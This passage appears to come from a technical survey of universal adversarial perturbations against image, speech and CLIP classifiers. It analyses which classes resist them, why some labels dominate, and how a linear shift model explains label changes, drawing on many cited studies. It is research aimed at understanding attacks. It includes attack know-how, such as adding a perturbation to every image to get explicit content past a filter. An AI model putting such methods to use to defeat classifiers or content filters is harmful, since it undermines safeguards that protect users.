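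Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, put numbers on this effect. They optimised a perturbation using only images from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with more classes:

| Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The five used for training | 65.2% | 2.0% |
| The other 95 | 70.4% | 16.8% |

Accuracy fell by 54 percentage points on the 95 classes that the optimisation never saw, compared with 63 on the five chosen ones. An attacker who wants to spare those 95 classes has to add a term to the optimisation that penalises changes to their labels. Zhang likewise found in the 2021 work on data-free perturbations that training on a single ImageNet class gave only a marginally lower overall fooling rate than training on all 1,000.

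By contrast, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that perturbations made for one class had little effect on others. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, an earlier version of their study of tissue images, they made one perturbation for each of nine tissue types. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 1.4% on the images used to train the perturbations and to 29.8% on new images of the same type. This gap may partly explain the weak effect on other types, since it suggests that the perturbations rely partly on details of their training images, which would help even less on a different tissue. Their universal perturbation, which they optimised differently, reduced accuracy to 12.3% on new images, so a perturbation made for one class is not necessarily stronger on that class than a universal one.

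The term "class-wise" describes only how a perturbation was computed, so finding out which rows of the fooling matrix it affects requires the full matrix.

Class-wise perturbations are also limited as attacks because the attacker must know the image's true class. Someone who submits a picture often does know what it shows. For example, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows a patient's diagnosis and picks the perturbation for that type of tissue. Benz and colleagues write that class-wise perturbations cannot work as attacks in practice because the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, which is too strong as a general rule.

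Gupta and colleagues accept the limitation but point out a use that avoids it. An attacker who wants to keep a classifier from giving label j can add the perturbation for class j to every image, for example to get pictures past a filter for explicit content. For this attack to work, all of column j in the matrix for that perturbation should be close to zero, because the perturbation could also push images of other classes into j.

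### Classes with low and high fooling rates

The fooling rate on VGG-16 averages 46% but varies widely between classes. Gupta and colleagues found that 77 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a fooling rate below 20% and 37 had one above 80%. Sampling error can't explain this spread, because if every class had a true rate of 46%, fewer than one class in 1,000 would fall below 20% in samples of 50 images.

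They then compared each class's rate on VGG-16 with its rate on ResNet-18. The average difference was 10.96 percentage points, and they conclude from this that some classes are inherently harder to fool than others. The counts for VGG-16 imply a standard deviation of about 18 or 19 points between classes. If rates on ResNet-18 were spread equally widely but unrelated to those on VGG-16, the average difference would be about 21 points. A difference of 11 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7, assuming that both sets of rates follow a bell curve. So largely the same classes are hard to fool with this method on both networks.

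It is less clear whether the classes themselves are resistant. Each class received a different perturbation, so a low rate may mean that the formula produced a poor perturbation for that class. The formula's approximations halve its strength on VGG-16, and they could fail for the same classes on both networks. This is a serious possibility because no CIFAR-10 class resisted once Benz and colleagues optimised a perturbation for each class.

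A very strong perturbation is no better for comparing classes, because too few images keep their original label. If 97% of images change label, only one or two of the 50 images in an average ImageNet row keep theirs. A more informative measure would be the smallest size limit at which an optimised perturbation fools half the images of a class. Classes that need a higher limit would be more resistant, regardless of how good any one formula is.

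### Images that resist several perturbations

The few images that a strong perturbation fails to fool are not a random selection. Zhang computed five universal perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs. Each failed on between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images, and any two of them failed on at least 1,028 of the same images. The study made the same comparison between perturbations for different networks. In the table, the last column gives the overlap that would occur if the two sets of images were unrelated:

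| Comparison | Resist the first | Resist the second | Resist both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perturbations for VGG-16 | 1,282 | 1,307 | 1,028 | 34 |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 1,309 | 1,816 | 962 | 48 |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 1,748 | 1,309 | 658 | 46 |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 4,745 | 4,890 | 2,749 | 464 |

The overlap is 30 times the chance level for two perturbations on the same network, and 6 to 20 times for the pairs of networks. Images that already had the dominant label could explain only a small part of the overlap, because a typical ImageNet label has about 50 validation images.

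Another possible explanation is that the network was more certain about these images. If the clean label's logit started far ahead, the gap would be hard for any perturbation to close. Anyone who has stored the logits can check this by comparing resistant images with fooled ones whose clean label had an equally large lead.

Zhang explains the resistance by what the images contain. In a preliminary comparison, the resistant images tended to have more edges and contrast, and often had repeating patterns.

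### Repeating patterns and high frequencies

The idea comes from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), in which Zhang, Benz and colleagues made a universal perturbation that pushes images towards the label "red panda" on VGG-19. It succeeded on all images in the weakest classes but only about 40% of those in the most resistant ones. The resistant classes had repeating patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, while the weak ones had smooth, even surfaces, such as a white washbasin.

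A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Smooth areas consist mostly of long waves, or low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine textures need short waves, or high frequencies. To measure how widely an image's content spreads over these frequencies, the study uses the entropy of its Fourier transform z:

E(z) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ P(z(i, j)) log P(z(i, j)),

where P is the probability of each value in the transformed image. Higher entropy indicates more high-frequency content.

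The proposed mechanism is a competition between the image and the perturbation. Universal perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, to which the network responds strongly, so an image can resist them only if it has plenty of high-frequency content of its own. Zhang and colleagues tested the network's sensitivity to high frequencies with hybrid pictures that combined the high frequencies of one photograph with the low frequencies of another. With one filter setting, VGG-19 gave the correct label for the high-frequency photograph 20.4% of the time and for the low-frequency one 0.5% of the time, although people mostly see the low-frequency one.

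They also used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, to compare how one of the later layers of VGG-19 responded to a clean image and to the same image plus the perturbation. The similarity was about 0.9 for high-entropy images and about 0 for low-entropy images. This is good evidence that a perturbation barely changes how the network processes some images and almost completely determines how it processes others.

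The evidence that frequency explains the ranking of classes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by attack success and by entropy, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. This supports the explanation only if they first subtracted the average rank, which would make 0.68 the usual rank correlation, and a high one. If they used the raw ranks from 1 to 1,000, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.75, and exactly opposite ones would score 0.50.

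The ranking may also depend on the target label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that its attack on CIFAR-100, averaged over seven networks, succeeded 93.6% of the time when aimed at "bicycle" and 40.5% when aimed at "road". For "road", success ranged from 14.6% on a ResNet to 93.1% on a vision transformer. Classes that resist a push towards "red panda" on VGG-19 may not resist a push towards another label, or the same push on another kind of network.

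### Newer work on vulnerable classes

Most recent studies of class differences use perturbations computed separately for each image. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 22 networks trained on perturbed images to make them harder to fool. For each class, they calculated an average lower bound on the l2 size of any perturbation that could change a correct prediction. Of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, 13 were weakest on "cat" and the other four on "dog", while ten were strongest on "automobile". All five ImageNet networks were strongest on the same class.

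Shah and colleagues suggest that the cause is in the images, since cats and dogs look alike and cars are distinctive. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also lists "cat" among the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes under image-by-image attacks, but alongside "deer".

These rankings do not carry over directly to the rows of a fooling matrix, because a bound for each image measures the distance to the closest decision boundary in any direction, whereas a universal perturbation pushes all images in one direction. Cat images may lie close to the boundary with dogs and still keep their label if the perturbation pushes them in another direction. A row can also change with the network. "Bird" was the only class to escape the universal perturbation on the ordinary ResNet-18, but Benz and colleagues list it among the vulnerable classes of a network trained to withstand such perturbations.

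*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested attacks on systems that compare two satellite images of the same place and label what has changed. The most vulnerable classes differed between datasets and between models, with no consistent order. According to the paper, a low success rate should not be read as resistance when a class is rare or the model rarely recognises it even without an attack. If a row of a fooling matrix has five images and none is fooled, the Wilson interval for its fooling rate still runs from 0% to 43%.

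## Reading the columns: dominant labels and why they appear

In the earlier example with four labels, the "dog" column of the fooling matrix contains 60% of cats, 48% of trucks and 42% of ships, which makes "dog" a dominant label. A large value in a dominant column is weak evidence of a link between two labels, because most other values in the column are large too.

The usual algorithms do not target any particular label. Even so, the classifier often assigns most of the perturbed images the same wrong label, out of the 999 possible for each ImageNet image.

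### The GoogLeNet graph

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one point for each label. An arrow runs from label i to label j if the perturbation makes the network classify the majority of images of class i as j. Each arrow corresponds to a matrix cell that holds more than half of its row's total. The graph split into separate components, and within each component most arrows led to a single label.

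The separate components are less informative than they look. Each label has at most one outgoing arrow, so each component can have only one end point or one loop. If 1,000 labels each had an arrow to another label chosen at random, the graph would typically have three or four components, but the label with the most incoming arrows would have only five or six. The evidence for dominant labels is therefore the large number of arrows pointing directly at the same label.

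The graph also leaves out quantities. An arrow looks the same whether it stands for 51% of a class or 99%, and a class without a majority has no arrow. For the classifier with 20 labels, Radji drew a fuller version that is another form of fooling matrix. Each arrow has an image count, and larger points mark labels that receive more images. Some labels again stood out by their size, although labels of the same category also had strong links to each other.

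### When a label counts as dominant

Vadillo and colleagues define dominance with thresholds. They call label j an attractor for label i if the perturbation turns at least a share α of the images with clean label i into j:

Fᵢⱼ ≥ α.

Label j is dominant if at least a share β of the images that did not already have it receive it:

P( k(x + v) = j | k(x) ≠ j ) ≥ β.

Vadillo and colleagues also offer an alternative definition, in which j is dominant if it is an attractor for at least a share ζ of the other labels. All three thresholds must be above 1/(K − 1), the share each wrong label would receive if the perturbation spread the images evenly over them. In practice, they require at least one third. This is demanding, because with 1,000 labels an even spread would give each wrong label 0.1%.

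In the four-label example, "dog" is an attractor for all three other labels and receives 50% of the images that were not already dogs, so it is dominant by both definitions. "Ship" receives at most 20% of any row and is not an attractor for any label.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a classifier has ten labels with equal numbers of images. If one label receives 34% of the images from each of three other labels and none from the remaining six, it is an attractor for a third of the other labels. It is therefore dominant by the alternative definition, although it receives only 11% of the other labels' images. If it instead receives every image from two labels and 20% from each of the remaining seven, it receives 38% of the images but is an attractor for only two of the nine labels.

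Whether a label counts as dominant also depends on whether its share is taken over the fooled clips or over all clips. One perturbation that Vadillo and colleagues computed for spoken commands sent 50% of the clips it fooled to "unknown" and 45% to "left", and they describe both labels as dominant in some runs. But neither label can have received more than about a quarter of all clips, which is below the threshold in the formula.

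### How concentrated the columns are

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured dominance on nine ImageNet networks. Their method adjusts a perturbation until the network's last hidden layer responds as differently as possible to an image with and without it. The method doesn't use a target label. The table gives the fooling rate, the most common adversarial label, the share of perturbed images that received it, and the combined shares of the three and five most common labels. The last three networks are vision transformers. Ye and colleagues identify labels by number, and the names here follow the standard ImageNet order.

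| Network | Fooling rate | Most common label | Top label | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | pillow | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | brain coral | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | brain coral | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | brain coral | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | bubble | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | theater curtain | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
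| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | spider web | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | strainer | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | umbrella | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

All nine labels pass the one-third threshold, but the columns differ in how concentrated they are. On ResNet-50, two further labels together receive almost a third of the images. On GoogLeNet, the second and third labels add only 1.5 percentage points. AlexNet has nearly the same fooling rate as VGG-16 but is far less concentrated, so a high fooling rate does not require an overwhelmingly dominant label.

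When one label dominates, the matrix contains fewer examples of other label changes. On VGG-16, only about 2,600 of the 50,000 images changed to a label other than brain coral, an average of fewer than three per row. On AlexNet, about 31,000 images changed to a label other than pillow. AlexNet therefore provides roughly twelve times as many useful images for finding label pairs, even though the perturbation is no stronger.

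Ye and colleagues appear to have computed the perturbations on the same 50,000 images they used for testing. This probably made little difference, since using only 1,000 of those images lowered the fooling rates of the six convolutional networks by less than one percentage point.

### Do dominant labels occupy large regions?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the earliest explanation when they presented the graph. They hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them good candidates for fooling most images, but they did not test this.

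Zhang tested this hypothesis on VGG-16 with a perturbation that had a fooling rate of 97.4% and made the network label 90.1% of all images brain coral. If the share of images with a given adversarial label depended only on the size of that label's region, and in direct proportion, brain coral would need a larger region than the other 999 labels combined. Random noise should then also make the network label most images brain coral. Noise changed the labels of 42.7% of the images, but only 50 images, or 0.1%, were labeled brain coral afterwards, about as many as a typical label has without noise. The test rules out this strict version of the hypothesis, though the 2016 paper never claimed that region size was the only cause or that the shares had to be proportional.

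Vadillo and colleagues gave their speech classifier a million random inputs, each a list of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1, and it classified every one as "silence". If any other label occupied more than about three millionths of the input space, at least one input would probably have received that label. Yet "silence" was never a dominant label in their experiments. "Left" often was, even though it occupies almost none of the space by this measure.

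Both tests leave out part of the space near natural inputs. A random list of 16,000 such numbers has an l2 norm of about 73, while the limit for the perturbations was 0.1. The million samples were hundreds of times further from any quiet recording than its perturbed version would be, and they measure the volume of the whole input space, most of which contains nothing like speech.

Zhang's noise starts from natural images but moves them in random directions. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, noise with a norm of 2,000 typically moves an image only about 5 units along any one direction. A universal perturbation of the same norm moves it 2,000 units along a single direction. The brain coral region could be close to most photographs along a few directions, and random noise would almost never reach it. So the tests are evidence against regions that are large in every direction, but not against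 regions that come close to many images along a few shared directions.

The dominant label can change with the images used to compute the perturbation, which is another objection to the idea that region size alone decides it. Zhang computed perturbations for VGG-16 from the images of a single class. Repeated runs with the same class mostly produced the same dominant label, but changing the class produced a new one. The network's regions do not depend on these images, so if region size alone decided the dominant label, it should have stayed the same.

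Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, found a weaker form of this effect. They computed perturbations from two large photograph collections, ImageNet and COCO, and tested them on ImageNet images. The table shows the dominant label and its share of the perturbed images:

| Network | Computed from ImageNet | Computed from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock, 84.1% | church, 85.2% |
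| VGG-19 | common iguana, 92.9% | common iguana, 87.9% |
| ResNet-152 | theater curtain, 84.4% | theater curtain, 84.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | carton, 77.5% | theater curtain, 74.3% |

The label changed for two networks and stayed the same for the other two. It also depends on the algorithm, since *FG-UAP* found brain coral on both VGG networks, where *Dominant Patterns* found sock, church and iguana. On VGG-16 alone, three different labels can each receive more than 84% of the images under some perturbation. Most images can therefore be moved to each of these labels, so being reachable does not explain why a particular run settles on one. On ResNet-152, by contrast, both methods and both image collections led to "theater curtain", which suggests that the bias toward one label is stronger in some networks than in others.

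### The perturbation as an image in its own right

Another explanation is that the dominant labels are those the network predicts for the perturbation alone. When Zhang gave VGG-16 only the perturbation, the network ranked the labels in almost exactly the same order as their average logits over all perturbed images. Most of the labels with the highest logits for the perturbation alone were also among the most common adversarial labels. *FG-UAP* similarly reports that, on all nine networks, the most common adversarial label was the one the network gave to the perturbation itself.

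Anyone who finds a dominant column can run one extra prediction, with the perturbation as the only input, to check whether the classifier gives the perturbation itself that column's label.

The match between the average logits does not rule out a strong influence of the photograph on each individual prediction. Averaging over 50,000 photographs cancels much of what is particular to each one and keeps what the perturbation adds to all of them.

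In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the influence of the picture and the pattern on the network's output for a single image. They calculated how closely the 1,000 logits for a combined input correlated with the logits for each of its parts. To check the measure, they added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs and gave the sums to VGG-19. In 445 cases, the network predicted the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

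They then added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to a randomly chosen photograph. The logits of the combined image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. With an untargeted perturbation, the correlation was still higher for the perturbation than for the photograph, but the gap was smaller. The logits of perturbations made for a single image correlated only weakly with those of the combined image. They conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that photographs act like background noise to them. For untargeted perturbations, the smaller gap supports a milder version of that claim.

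#### Where in the network the pattern takes over

Zhang also compared the responses layer by layer, using 100 images. In the first few layers of VGG-16, the response to a perturbed image resembled the response to the clean image, but in most later layers it was closer to the response to the perturbation alone. *Dominant Patterns* found the same trend on VGG-19 with 10,000 test images and another measure of similarity. The perturbation already dominated the response by the end of the feature-extraction layers, before the layers that convert features into logits.

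Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how evenly each layer's activity is spread over its units. They converted a layer's activations into values that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is high if many units have similar activations and low if a few stand out. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers. Some perturbed images had lower entropy in the middle layers. In the deep layers the two groups separated clearly, and the entropy for perturbed images was close to that for the perturbation alone. They observed similar results on six other networks and based a defence on this finding.

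They interpret the drop as a sign that a few features from the perturbation control the prediction. This fits the layer-by-layer comparisons, but entropy also falls if every activation in a layer grows by the same factor, because the conversion to pₖ exaggerates differences between large activations. A perturbation that only made the whole layer respond more strongly could therefore produce part of the drop. All the perturbations in this analysis were aimed at chosen labels, so the result concerns how a perturbation produces a given label, not which label an untargeted algorithm will produce most often.

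#### What the features are like

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined whether universal perturbations contain anything that resembles their target label. They computed targeted perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. When magnified, the perturbations showed shapes such as birds, dog heads and the outlines of cars. They also cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the ones in which a person could most easily recognise it.

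In a further experiment, Park and colleagues measured how much real information about a class the patterns carry. They gave each training photograph a random new label, added the universal perturbation for that label and trained a fresh network on the results. Only the perturbation linked a photograph to its new label. On ordinary test photographs, the network was 23.2% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations made separately for each image, accuracy reached 74.5%.

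A universal perturbation therefore contains some real evidence for its label, but much less than perturbations made for single images do. This may explain why a network can classify a pattern as an iguana with full confidence when a person sees abstract texture. Park and colleagues studied only targeted perturbations, but suggest that untargeted ones may be similar because these usually push most images towards one label.

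#### Why an untargeted algorithm would make such a pattern

If the network classifies a pattern on its own as brain coral, we would expect it to give photographs the same label when the pattern is added. Zhang's algorithm can find such a pattern without being given a target label. It is designed only to make the logits of a perturbed image differ from those of the clean image. One fixed output can differ from almost all the clean outputs at once, so driving every image towards that output is an efficient solution.

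Zhang also tried the opposite objective, making the logits of perturbed images as similar as possible to those of the pattern alone, which rewards dominance directly. The fooling rate was lower on four of five networks, dropping from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152. But *Dominant Patterns* used essentially the same objective and reached 94.2% on ResNet-152, so the gap in Zhang's comparison may come from details of the optimisation. Across the two studies, pushing the output away from that of the clean image and pulling it towards that of the pattern can each produce strong perturbations with a dominant label.

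*FG-UAP* links dominance to neural collapse, an effect seen late in classifier training, when the last hidden layer's responses to images of the same class become nearly identical. According to the paper, this makes it easier for one perturbation to move many images together. Ye and colleagues used the predicted labels as classes and measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. They found that the collapse became stronger once they added the perturbation.

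Neural collapse gives a good reason why images in the same row change label together, but it explains the columns less completely. The theory describes the class averages as a simple, symmetric arrangement, and in a perfectly symmetric arrangement no label would have an advantage over the others. Something else must make perturbed images more likely to be labeled brain coral than most of the other 999 classes.

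### Are some labels easier to trigger?

Vadillo and colleagues propose that a network is more sensitive to the features of some labels than to those of others. Their evidence comes from speech, not images. The classifier is a small convolutional network that sorts one-second clips into 12 labels with 85.5% accuracy. The perturbations are faint sounds added to the clips.

They first tested what happens when an algorithm cannot use its favourite labels. The algorithm is an audio version of the 2016 method. To bar a label, they removed its boundaries from the search and rejected any update that gave a clip that label. They computed ten perturbations under each condition:

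| Barred labels | Most common adversarial label | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | "left" in 6 runs, "unknown" in 3, "up" in 1 | 37.9% |
| "left" | "unknown" in 9 runs, "up" in 1 | 34.9% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" in 7 runs, "right" in 2, "go" in 1 | 33.8% |

When a dominant label was barred, another took its place, usually with more than 80% of the fooled clips. The average fooling rate fell by only four percentage points in total. Dominance therefore does not depend on one exceptional label. The order in which the labels took over suggests a ranking, with "left" and "unknown" at the top and "up" next.

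A separate experiment tested this ranking without any speech clips. For each of the 12 labels, Vadillo and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to make the network as confident as possible that the noise itself belonged to that label. They kept the same size limit and made 100 perturbations per label. When they added these sounds to real clips, between 83% and 96% of the fooled clips received the chosen label, depending on the label. These were the average fooling rates:

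| Label of the perturbation | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| left | 32.6% |
| unknown | 30.3% |
| up | 25.5% |
| stop | 25.1% |
| no | 23.5% |
| right | 23.3% |
| go | 23.0% |
| down | 22.6% |
| off | 21.6% |
| on | 19.5% |
| silence | 17.9% |
| yes | 16.9% |

The top three labels are in the same order as in the runs with barred labels. The agreement is not perfect, because "right" and "go" were dominant in some runs and "stop" never was, although "stop" had a slightly higher rate than either. "Silence" was one of the weakest labels, even though the network assigned it to every point in the random sample of the input space. At least on this network, the volume of a label's region does not predict how strongly its features attract real clips.

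This is the best evidence for unequal sensitivity, because it predicts the dominant labels from patterns made without the untargeted algorithm. It also shows how much of the effect comes from the pattern's own label. A sound made only to resemble "left", without using any recording, fooled the classifier on 32.6% of the clips, while the full algorithm averaged 37.9%.

Vadillo and colleagues also tracked three quantities while the algorithm built its perturbations: the fooling rate, the share of clips that received the dominant label and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that label. These are the average correlations over the ten unrestricted runs:

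| Quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fooling rate and confidence in the perturbation's label | 0.79 |
| Fooling rate and share with the dominant label | 0.87 |
| Share with the dominant label and confidence in the perturbation's label | 0.91 |

The figures are consistent with the explanation but add little evidence beyond the direct test. They compare successive steps within a run, and all three quantities tend to rise as the perturbation improves. Quantities that rise together will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Comparing finished perturbations would be more informative, although ten runs are few for that.

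#### A similar result for images

*FG-UAP* reports a comparable experiment on VGG-16, where brain coral was the dominant label under the untargeted perturbation. It also tests targeted perturbations for brain coral and ten randomly chosen labels. The brain coral perturbation gave 94% of images its target label, compared with between 73% and 84% for the random labels. With the earlier method DF-UAP, the results were 91% for brain coral and between 24% and 82% for the random labels.

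So the label that the algorithm found without a target was also the easiest of the 11 to target. This supports the explanation from speech, though a sample of 11 can't show where brain coral ranks among 1,000 labels. The high rates for the random labels suggest that most labels can fill a column if someone optimises for them. That makes it more plausible that a different set of training images or a different algorithm can change the dominant label from brain coral to sock.

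Sensitivity and training images can therefore both influence which labels dominate. A network may have many labels within reach, some easier to reach than others, and the training images may determine which one the algorithm reaches first. Vadillo and colleagues found that the directions in which their network was most vulnerable also led mainly to "left" and "unknown", so the explanation is compatible with a geometric one.

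It remains unclear why a network is more sensitive to some labels, but texture may be one reason. In the *FG-UAP* results, brain coral, theater curtains, spider webs and strainers all have fine, repeating textures, and universal perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. A faint repeating pattern may be enough to make the network predict a label it associates with texture, while a label that depends on an object's overall shape may need larger changes. Pillows, bubbles and umbrellas fit this explanation less well, so it would need to be tested on many more labels.

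### The same perturbation with different lists of labels

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of labels. With CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match images with text, the user supplies a list of possible labels in words. CLIP then chooses the label whose text representation is closest to its representation of the image. The user can therefore add one perturbation to many kinds of images and use a different list of labels each time.

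Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, did this with untargeted perturbations that they computed from a large collection of CLIP networks. The l-infinity limit was 12, slightly above the usual 10. They tested the result on a CLIP network from OpenAI that was not in the collection:

| Images and labels | Most common label | Share | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | ray | 99.2% | – |
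| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | ship | 87.6% | airplane, 8.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ice warning | 76.0% | stop, 4.3% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | cheese factory | 30.7% | trench, 10.7% |
| ImageNet | jay | 18.0% | dust jacket, 3.4% |
| Food101 (dishes) | cheese plate | 16.7% | grilled cheese sandwich, 14.6% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | Bentley Arnage Sedan 2009 | 9.8% | Honda Odyssey Minivan 2012, 8.0% |

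Only the first three datasets have a label above the one-third threshold. Huang and colleagues conclude that these perturbations do not consistently steer the network towards a specific class. A perturbation can still be strong without a dominant label. The most effective version removed 65% of the accuracy on Stanford Cars, averaged over nine CLIP networks, even though no car model received more than a tenth of the images in the test above.

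Part of the variation probably comes from the label lists. If the perturbation moves CLIP's representations of most images in a similar direction, the dominant label will be whichever text lies closest to where they end up. The food results suggest something like this, since the three most common labels were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake", with a combined share of 44%. On SUN397, the most common label was "cheese factory". Huang and colleagues suggest that the ice warning sign may have been dominant because the network associates it with a cheese-like texture. To a person, the perturbations look more like buildings covered in scraps of text.

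A shared direction does not fully explain which labels dominate, though. Almost every perturbed CIFAR-100 image was classified as "ray", but neither of ImageNet's ray labels, electric ray and stingray, was among that dataset's three most common adversarial labels. CIFAR photographs are also only 32 by 32 pixels and contain little of the fine detail that seems to help an image resist a perturbation, so the large share of CIFAR images that end up in the dominant labels may be due to the photographs as much as to the labels.

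A researcher could run a cleaner experiment with CLIP by removing "ray" from the CIFAR-100 label list and repeating the predictions with the same images and perturbation. If most images moved to one other label, the perturbation would be pushing them all to roughly the same place. If they scattered over many labels, the 99.2% would be due more to the word "ray" itself.

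## From label changes to decision boundaries

To infer from a table of label changes which decision boundaries the images crossed, a researcher needs a model of how the perturbation changes the logits. A linear classifier is the simplest model because the perturbation changes its logits by the same amounts for every image.

### One shift for every image

Adding a perturbation v to an image x changes a linear classifier's logit for label j to

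fⱼ(x + v) = wⱼ · (x + v) + bⱼ = fⱼ(x) + wⱼ · v.

The last term does not depend on x. We call it the shift of label j and write it as sⱼ. The adversarial label is then the label with the highest value of fⱼ(x) + sⱼ. Only the differences between shifts matter, so the shifts (−1, 3, 1) and (0, 4, 2) have the same effect on every prediction.

Suppose that a classifier has three labels and that two images, A and B, both have the clean label 1. The table shows their logits under the shift (−1, 3, 1) at several strengths:

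| Shift | Logits of A | Label of A | Logits of B | Label of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 1) | 1 | (5, 1, 3.5) | 1 |
| Half: (−0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | (4.5, 5.5, 1.5) | 2 | (4.5, 2.5, 4) | 1 |
| Full: (−1, 3, 1) | (4, 7, 2) | 2 | (4, 4, 4.5) | 3 |
| Double: (−2, 6, 2) | (3, 10, 3) | 2 | (3, 7, 5.5) | 2 |

At full strength, A and B get different labels even though they had the same clean label and received the same perturbation. Each moves to its runner-up, the label with the second-highest logit on the clean image. At double strength, both get label 2, because the perturbation shifts label 2's logit more than label 3's, and the difference now exceeds label 3's lead over label 2 on the clean image B.

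In general, if the perturbation is t times as strong, label j overtakes the clean label i when

t(sⱼ − sᵢ) > fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x).

The left side is what j gains on i, and the right side is i's lead on the clean image. When t is small, only images with a small lead change label. Usually only one rival is that close, so the new label is the runner-up. When t is large, the leads hardly matter and every image moves to the label with the largest shift. The model therefore predicts that the matrix of a weak perturbation will show changes to many runners-up, and that a single column will come to dominate as the perturbation grows.

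A perturbation that only lowers the logit of one label is an exception. However strong it is, it changes the label of each image it fools to that image's runner-up label. For example, if the shift is (−3, 0, 0), image A becomes label 2 and image B becomes label 3, and a larger shift of the same form gives the same labels.

### A test for a shared shift

The inequality also gives a way to check the model against a finished matrix. The clean label's lead is never negative, so apart from exact ties, images can change from i to j only if sⱼ > sᵢ, and from j to i only if sᵢ > sⱼ. If the shifts are the same for all images, a matrix can't contain both cats that become dogs and dogs that become cats, or longer loops such as cat to dog to fox to cat.

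A linear classifier therefore could not produce the invented matrix that swaps cats with dogs. Nor could it produce the earlier example with four labels, in which 60 cats become dogs and 10 dogs become cats. In practice, a few changes in the opposite direction would not be enough to reject the linear model, because clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 makes the added pattern differ slightly between images.

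This test requires only that the shifts be the same for every image, so the classifier need not be linear. With stored logits, one can also measure the shifts directly by subtracting each image's clean logits from its perturbed ones. If the difference sⱼ − sᵢ varies little between images compared with its average, the constant-shift model is a good approximation for that pair of labels.

Some published correlations give a rough idea of how far a deep network departs from linearity. When two photographs are added together, a linear classifier's logits for the combined image equal the sum of its logits for each photograph, apart from a constant for each label. If the two photographs' logits are unrelated and the constants are small, the squares of their correlations with the combined logits add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 1,000 pairs. The correlations averaged 0.74 and 0.27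 when the network gave the combined image the label of one of the photographs, and 0.63 and 0.33 otherwise. Allowing for the spread around these averages, the squares add up to about 0.68 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so simple addition explains only about 60% of the variation in the combined logits. A second photograph is a much larger change than a universal perturbation, so the linear model may work better for perturbations.

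A shared shift does not explain their targeted "sea lion" perturbation well, at least on the one photograph they plotted. The perturbed logits had almost no correlation with the photograph's own logits. With a shared shift alone, even a correlation of 0.1 would require the shifts to vary about ten times as much between labels as the photograph's logits do. More likely, the perturbation also weakened the network's response to the photograph.

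### What happens as the perturbation grows

Several researchers have varied the size of a perturbation, but their results test only part of the prediction about runners-up and dominant labels. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled a universal perturbation for CaffeNet to a range of l2 norms and reported the fooling rate at each norm, but not the adversarial labels. Vadillo and colleagues did the same for speech with norms of up to 200, but reported the labels only at a norm of 100.

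Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, come closest to testing the prediction. They looked for directions in image space associated with particular labels and moved images along them in steps. On four combinations of network and dataset, the share of images that changed to the associated label rose steadily with the size of the step. This supports the prediction for strong perturbations, although they chose the directions because of their association with that label. They did not report whether images that changed label early switched to their runner-up labels.

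A direct test would need only the stored logits and a few extra runs. A researcher could scale one untargeted perturbation to ten sizes and calculate, at each size, the share of fooled images that received their runner-up label. Under the model, this share should start high and fall as the perturbation grows. The researcher should leave out images whose runner-up is the dominant label, because the predicted label for them is the same at small and large sizes.

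### Boundaries that face the same way

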